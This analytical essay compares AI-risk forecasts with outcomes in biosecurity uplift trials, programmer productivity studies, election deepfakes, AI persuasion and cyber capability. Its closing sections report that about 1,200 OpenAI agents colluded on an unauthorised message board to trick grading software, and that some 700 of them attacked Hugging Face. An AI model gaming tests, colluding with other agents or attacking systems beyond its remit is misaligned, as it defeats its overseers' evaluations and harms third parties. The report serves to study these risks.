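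Two of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists on a written test, but at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. Making a virus is a far more direct step towards an epidemic than answering questions about one. Perhaps some experts thought that expert-level advice would also help skilled attackers with worse pathogens. More probably, people cannot reliably tell 1.25 from 1.5 per cent when they estimate something so rare, so the direction of the change deserves more trust than its size.

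Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, made roughly that case in a TIME report carried by WISH Pittsburgh. The report noted that rare events are hard to forecast and that the respondents had a poor grasp of how fast AI was moving. Rosenberg said it did seem that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

The experts were more hopeful about precautions. In the influenza scenario, they lowered their estimate of the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If they are right, these precautions could be justified even if the danger is uncertain, because they would remove most of the added risk.

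### Models, tests and the burden of proof

We can estimate how much the change in standard mattered by applying the 2025 standard to the earlier evidence. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its trial could detect only very large effects. That trial alone could not have ruled out meaningful help from GPT-4, so it would not have justified reassurance under the 2025 standard. Applying the earlier standard to later evidence gives a similar result. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that novices with its model wrote somewhat better attack plans, but that even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. That result would not have changed the minds of reviewers who wanted proof covering the whole route to an attack. The change in standard could therefore have reversed the published verdicts without any progress in AI.

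But AI progress mattered too, and Anthropic's decision is the best evidence of that. The company had cleared its earlier models under a similar rule, but could not clear Opus 4. Outsiders have to trust the company's judgment on this, but scores on fixed tests are also evidence of progress. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* cites eight biology benchmarks on which AI had been improving quickly compared with experts, and a change in the burden of proof can't explain rising scores on the same questions.

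New tests made that progress look more sudden than it was. According to the virology test's creators, public models had overtaken the experts many months before anyone could confirm it. Some of the alarm in spring 2025 was therefore about abilities that models already had. Better tests can also reduce alarm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

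The verdicts also came from people with different jobs. The researchers in 2024 were mostly reporting what they had shown, and a scientist who has not shown an effect should say so. The companies in 2025 were deciding how to release a product, and an unproven danger can be reason enough to act. RAND's trial could have supported both kinds of verdict. Its margin of error included zero, so it did not prove uplift. It could rule out an increase of a full point on the nine-point scale but not one of half a point, so whether it ruled out danger depends on how large an increase would have been dangerous.

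A test can therefore settle little until someone says how much uplift is too much, and OpenAI admitted in 2024 that nobody knew. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* later set a definite threshold. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza virus and helps people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would call "satisfactory". On RAND's scale that means at least 7, and the best plan in its trial had scored 5.24, so by this measure the models of 2023 were not close.

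The report estimates that, without further safeguards, crossing the threshold would raise expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. It puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic after the threshold is crossed at 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave a median of 0.6 per cent. Even a clear result on uplift would therefore leave a very wide range of estimates of the risk.

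The "cannot rule out" rule also has a weakness. A small, insensitive trial, which produced reassurance under the old rule, now produces a warning, even though it still shows little about the model. A developer that runs poor tests could keep a model in the "High" category indefinitely.

### The developers' verdicts in 2026

By 2026 some of the evidence could meet even the older standard, at least for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But they did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that they sometimes failed to get the right answer from the models or didn't accept it when they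 did.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with PhD biologists. Those with AI earned 64 per cent of the available marks on a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The judges still did not consider any plan fully workable. OpenAI had found weak evidence of such a gain among biologists in 2024.

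In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This was a stronger verdict than the one on Opus 4, when Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger. But Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's next threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. The concern had also shifted from novices to skilled and well-funded groups, who have less to learn but are better able to use what they learn.

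OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises to give trusted defenders access to the company's models, speed up medical countermeasures and build earlier warning systems. These plans suggest that OpenAI thinks the danger is real, but they don't measure the risk, and they present the company's product as part of the solution.

Experts outside the companies still had not agreed. In July 2026 Axios reported that engineering a genuinely new pathogen still took rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments, though AI was speeding up all of this. A month later, its *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) described the size of the danger from advances in biology as "hotly debated by experts".

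### Were the early verdicts too calm?

RAND's verdict has held up well for the models tested. Three years later, biologists with far better AI were still writing plans that judges found unworkable in some respect, so a chatbot from the summer of 2023 is unlikely to have given ordinary teams a dangerous advantage. Mouton and colleagues dated their finding and warned that it could stop being true. People who repeated it without the date understated the danger.

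OpenAI's verdict was slightly too reassuring. The company's data suggested a small benefit for biologists, but the statistical correction made it easy to overlook. Anthropic later found a clear benefit in the same group. "Mild" was probably accurate, but many readers took "not statistically significant" to mean there was no benefit.

The 2024 review is harder to judge because it described "current" models but drew most of its controlled evidence from models released in 2023. The newest model in its main table was nine months old. When the review appeared, public models may already have been better than virologists at solving laboratory problems. Peppin and colleagues therefore probably understated the knowledge AI could provide, though their conclusion about immediate risk could still have been correct. They also discussed the newer o1, which OpenAI thought could help experts plan how to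 reproduce a known threat but could not replace the practical skills that non-experts lacked.

The experts who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 made the clearest error. They misjudged how fast AI would improve. Statistical caution and a fear of sounding dramatic had little to do with it, because they were making forecasts and did not need to prove anything.

Amodei's forecast was better on timing. The two to three years he had forecast ended in July 2026, a month after Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But he had told the Senate that many more people might become able to carry out large attacks, and a finding about groups that already have money and skill does not show that. The finding also came from his own company and concerned a version of the model that the public could not use.

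## Do experts overestimate what AI lets people do in practice?

Biologists who predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test only after 2030 were off by at least five years. In the same year, another group of experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. The first group was forecasting AI's capabilities, while the second was forecasting its effect on what people can do. Few forecasts of this second kind have been tested, because someone has to record a prediction and then run a long experiment on people. The best examples so far are two trials from 2025, one with novices in biology and one with experienced programmers.

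### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group had the internet but no AI tools, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

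Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

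Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is too small to show which group was better, but AI clearly did not enable most novices to do this work.

AI did seem to help with parts of it. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner in this task. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps as well, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They made many comparisons, so one significant result could be luck, but so many small differences in the same direction make a modest benefit likely.

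### What forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each study group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had also needed rough estimates to decide how many participants to recruit.

| Source of the estimate | Internet only | With AI | Expected gain |
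|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The median forecast for the AI group was about 22 percentage points too high, an error too large for chance to explain. If each novice with AI had a 27 per cent chance of success, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed in about one in a million trials. Even with the superforecasters' estimate of 16 per cent, a result that low would occur in less than 1 per cent of trials.

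Forecasters also overrated the people who had only the internet, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. Their median forecast for that group was about 5 points too high, roughly a quarter of the error for the AI group, though those 5 points could be due to chance alone. Virologists' forecasts were 23 points too high for the internet group and 35 too high for the AI group, so about two-thirds of their error for the AI group came from overrating beginners in general. Perhaps they had done such tasks so often that they had forgotten how hard the tasks are to learn.

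The virologists' forecasts look more accurate as estimates of how much AI multiplies the chance of success. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply 2 times. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, and its best estimate for the core sequence was also 1.3. That estimate is very uncertain, and the virologists' ratio comes from dividing one median by another, so it may not match what any of them believed. Still, the comparison suggests that the virologists may have been nearly right about how much AI helps, even though their forecasts of novices' success were the furthest off.

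Experts both underestimated and overestimated what novices could do. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder than the consulted experts and the pilot tests had suggested.

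Hong and colleagues also cite social science research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of experimental treatments. Some of the overestimate may therefore come from a habit of expecting any intervention to work, whether it's a chatbot or a teaching method. The ranking of the forecasters is also uncertain, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

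The mistake had only a small effect on forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk. The institute had asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. By the institute's own count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, although its summary says that most lowered them.

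That was roughly in line with how much weight the forecasters gave such trials. If a repeat trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only about double the risk, presumably because an attack also requires materials, planning and the intent to kill.

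### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

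The programmers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. The trial's result implies that it would take them about 119. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists forecast about 61 minutes and 54 machine learning specialists forecast 62.

After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Their estimates for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, so they misjudged AI's contribution rather than their work in general. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them, including surveys of staff at AI companies.

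Between the second and eighth weeks, novices in the laboratory who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. The difference from the programmers may come from feedback. A novice who follows bad advice about cells can see that the cells have died, but a programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

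METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers needed 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new programmers needed 4 per cent less, with a margin from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both margins include no change at all, so either result could be due to chance.

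METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured, because of a selection effect. A growing number of programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Some participants also ran AI agents on several tasks at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

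The programmers' forecast of a 24 per cent time saving was badly wrong in the spring of 2025, but if METR is right, it may have been about right within a year. A forecast of AI's effect can be too high when people make it and become too low as the tools improve. But METR calls its new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change, so nobody can yet say how early the forecast was.

### More code, little more software

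Even when AI saves a lot of time on one task, the final product may change very little. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from simple autocompletion to agents that work alone, the number of saved code changes rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of finished versions they released by 30 per cent.

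The drop was steeper for agents that work alongside the programmer, which increased lines of code by 741 per cent but releases by only 20 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased.

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what to release and find users for it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and matter equally at some stage of production. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of that stage is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If AI raises C to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24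 per cent. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues' results show how someone who judged AI's effect by the amount of code it writes could overestimate its effect on finished software. They don't show that any expert was wrong, because the study collected no forecasts. The study is also limited because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, measures quality only indirectly, and relies on programmers who chose for themselves when to adopt the tools.

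Radiology is an older example of the same confusion. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read medical scans better than they could. Ten years later hospitals were still training them. Hinton had treated a forecast about how well AI would read images as a forecast about whether hospitals would need radiologists. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses, so a program could equal them at reading images and still not replace them. People remember this prediction because it failed, so it isn't evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

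### Why high scores did not help the novices more

By early 2025, AI was outscoring most virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems, which is one reason forecasters expected it to help beginners so much. One explanation for why it helped less than expected is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain from practice but can't easily put into words. A chatbot can describe a healthy cell, but a beginner still has to recognise one under a microscope. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

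Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. They produced good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). It reports that incorrect advice was frequent and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

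If bad advice was the main obstacle for the novices, their results could improve quickly with better models, which can fix bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

Beginners also have trouble making use of a model that can give good advice. An expert who writes a test question uses the right technical terms and includes the relevant facts, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent on the virology test, Hindustan Times reports. They did better than the expert virologists but much worse than OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use, did alone.

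In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, even though the cells' appearance mattered. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed in the cell task. More use may not help, or people may have asked for more help when they were already in trouble, which would hide a real benefit.

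The programmers, by contrast, knew their projects well enough to recognise poor suggestions. They accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI produced, but checking and repairing its work took time. The AI also lacked much of their unwritten knowledge about the code. Becker and colleagues think AI might considerably speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so their result may not apply to most programmers.

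Tests can also use tidier data than real work does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, and explains that earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers. Such a selection tends to leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work. Trained scientists seem to face a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

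### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Because so few people completed the core tasks, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it, which implies odds about 2.7 times as high with AI. The trial could easily have missed a relative gain of that size. It is much stronger evidence against the forecast of 27 per cent itself, because about 21 people in the AI group would have had to succeed, and only four did.

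Using a pooled model, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made them somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it less convincing than the comparison they had planned, but it uses more of the data. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there probably wasn't a large effect.

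The benefit was larger on written tasks. The fourfold gain in novices' accuracy in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* has a range of 2.63 to 6.87, the bottom of which is just above the top of the range for laboratory work. The two studies measured different things, and the study of written tasks had only 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the question-and-answer work. Even so, the difference fits the view that AI helped people find answers much more than carry out experiments.

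The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its estimate too high or too low. Participants received a working laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker without expertise would find the work harder. But participants had only eight weeks, could work only four hours a day, and couldn't study at home. More people in the AI group had reached the later steps, and some of those who reached them might have finished with more time. A determined attacker might also spend months learning to use the models well.

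Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, argues in a post for METR (2026) that the result should make people think the risk in mid-2025 was lower than test scores had suggested. He doesn't want companies to wait for a more alarming trial before building safeguards, because safeguards take months to develop. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so he proposes running a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and he thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

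No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, but the median forecast is that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11 per cent in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6 and 7.5 per cent for 2026, which is a very narrow range given that one person more or less in a group of 77 changes the result by 1.3 points. The forecasters expected too much from the 2025 models and may now be underestimating later ones.

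## Have the harms experts warned of arrived, and when?

Researchers could use a harmless virus to test whether AI helps novices produce viruses, but they can't stage a national election or a real loss of control over AI. For most harms, they have to wait and compare the warning with what happened. Brysse and colleagues did this for the climate by comparing projected changes with measured ones. The comparison is rougher for AI because most warnings included no number and many had no date, but four well-known cases at least show which way people erred.

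| Subject | What people said | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2, an early language model | February 2019: too risky to release in full | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Danger overstated |
| AI fakes in elections | January 2024: AI is amplifying falsehoods that could destabilise societies | No conclusive evidence that fakes affected results that year | Danger overstated |
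| AI's hacking ability | November 2025: doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months, then faster | Ability understated |
| AI agents exceeding their authority | 2023: sceptics gave a related event a 5% chance by 2030, the concerned 30% | July 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked another company | Sceptics probably too low |

### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-2 wrote fairly coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who signed it.

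The warning was more tentative than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It wrote that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar topics, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's main concern was that language models were becoming easier to steer, which would make them more useful to people with bad intentions. The digital-rights group EFF still criticised OpenAI's release strategy and warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky.

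OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of the August version could still change the company's plans. In November OpenAI released the full model, and *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions. But propagandists could have used the model. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

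OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 probably doesn't explain the lack of known harm. The record up to November 2019 can't settle the question, since OpenAI had not yet published the full model. But several outside researchers had copied GPT-2 in whole or in part during that year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from November anyone could download the original. If OpenAI's caution had been preventing large amounts of fake text, they should have appeared then. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptics, point out in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that similar fears before the 2020 American election did not come true. Neither did predictions of widespread misinformation after Meta released a much more powerful model in 2023. Some misuse surely went unnoticed, because good fake text is hard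 to detect, but misuse on the scale people feared would have been difficult to miss.

At least two of the four misuses on OpenAI's list happened later, with better models. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The campaign began in July 2025, more than six years after the GPT-2 announcement, and OpenAI reported it in October 2026. It may not have been the first of its kind.

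The 2019 warning therefore overstated the danger from GPT-2 but correctly predicted what people would do with its successors. Anyone who had spent money in 2019 to prepare for a wave of machine-written news would have spent it too early. Similarly, NASA warned in 1992 that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic, and one did in the winter of 2010–11.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's biggest short-term risk (Raina, 2024, *Year of elections*). It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, later wrote in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that the forum had ranked AI-powered misinformation first. That makes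 the failed warning sound more specific than it was, because the forum had ranked misinformation of every kind.

Many people applied the warning to the elections due that year, which gave it a deadline, unlike OpenAI's earlier warning. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected election results in 2024. AI fakes were rare compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and their audiences often already agreed with the message. The institute found far more viral AI falsehoods in the American campaign than in the other elections it had studied, but still called the number moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

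Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak at campaign events. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In a separate count of misinformation about the American election, cheap fakes, such as slowed-down videos and misleading cuts, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

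Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they were judging their own forecast. The database must also have missed some fakes, especially those shared in private messages. But another list of election deepfakes worldwide had only 133 entries, and a fake that changed a national result would probably have attracted attention.

In their view, the people who raised the alarm focused too much on the supply of false stories. AI makes these stories cheaper to produce, but readers have no more attention to give them and mostly want to hear that their side is right. Similarly, programmers can use AI to produce far more code without producing much more software that people use.

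Precautions may partly explain the quiet year. In the month before the American vote, OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about costs, a determined propagandist could have made those images another way. Legal and social penalties may have mattered more. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, because hidden fakes could lead to lawsuits and damage their reputations.

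### A larger test in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test, because campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Two weeks before the vote, Solender (2026) published *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) said the advertisements had not been decisive. Many were too absurd to deceive anyone, such as one that showed four left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse.

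This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Democrats won by a landslide, much as the polls had predicted, and advertisements that moved a point or two of the vote towards the Republicans could have gone unnoticed. Individual races are no more informative, because their results conflict. Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI-generated advertisement that showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the Texas Republican primary. His campaign then made AI-generated attacks on the Democrat James Talarico, but Paxton lost.

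Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked. He fears changed votes less than a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. In 2019 OpenAI advised the public to become more sceptical of what it found online. Some people may now be too sceptical, since PetaPixel reports that social media users were more likely to mistake real photographs for AI fakes than the reverse. A politician can exploit this by dismissing an embarrassing but authentic recording as fake.

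### AI that argues back

Unlike a fake video, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this ability with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it another 4.6 points.

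Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. They were as persuasive as the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to a debater's length and speed. This limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

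These results count against the sceptics' explanation of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that it is extremely hard to convince people of false claims from the other political side, with or without AI. But 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. However, opinions about a policy may be easier to change than party loyalty, and most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

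People would also have to talk to the AI. The participants were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had talked to a chatbot designed to push them in the same direction, average opinion among all adults would have moved by about 1 point immediately and by 0.15 of a point after several months. These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentage points of the vote, but a 1-point shift just before a very close election could matter.

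The warnings about 2024 therefore overstated the danger, and those about 2026 probably did too. But the sceptics were right partly because few people discuss politics with chatbots, which could change well before the next presidential election.

### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of AI's hacking ability erred in the opposite direction. The institute sets AI systems self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and, like METR, works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied, according to AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

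The institute put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. The newest models exceeded even the faster pace, but it is unclear by how much because the institute had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The institute said its curve described past results and did not predict future ones, so it is a little unfair to call the estimates failed forecasts. But a company that had planned its defences around the eight-month figure would have prepared for weaker attackers than it soon faced. The two underestimates are also not independent, because both trends were based on many of the same tasks and models.

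Least-drama bias is an unlikely cause. The institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so that it could compare new models with old ones. In its larger exercises it allowed up to 100 million, and thought models would do still better with more. It said plainly that the limit makes its figures too low. The IPCC, by contrast, did not present its 2007 sea-level range as a lower bound.

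Higher test scores do not show how much damage AI will do. The institute also built two imitation company networks, and Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The institute wrote that its evidence could not show how well such abilities would work against defended systems in the real world. An expert could have underestimated the test scores and still overestimated the damage, as happened with biology in 2025.

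### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into a real company's systems. Before then, the evidence that AI would defy its operators had come mostly from staged experiments. In February Bengio and colleagues still described such behaviour as rudimentary and confined to particular laboratory settings. But the AI Security Institute's first report on trends had found that AI systems were quickly getting better at the skills they would need to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

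Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skill had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that much of the traffic was about ways to trick the software that marked the answers. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that software worked (SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

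The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of access to its models. Their findings reflect badly enough on the company to be credible. OpenAI published its own account the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it had still not disclosed everything.

In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group gave six times the probability that the sceptics did to a developer trying to disable an AI system that sought power. The events of 2026 may not strictly meet that description, but they are much closer to what the concerned group expected. Bengio and colleagues fairly described the evidence available to them, but it was out of date within five months.

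### How much a faulty test can show

A sceptic can reasonably answer that the incident is little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and they attacked a target outside the test. OpenAI's barriers failed, and a test with no route to the outside world would have contained the agents. The investigators found that the agents were trying to pass the test, which is very different from seeking control over people.

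The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agents read one another's messages, so a single idea could have spread to hundreds of them. If the correlation between any two agents' behaviour were 0.5, all 1,200 would provide about as much information as two independent agents.

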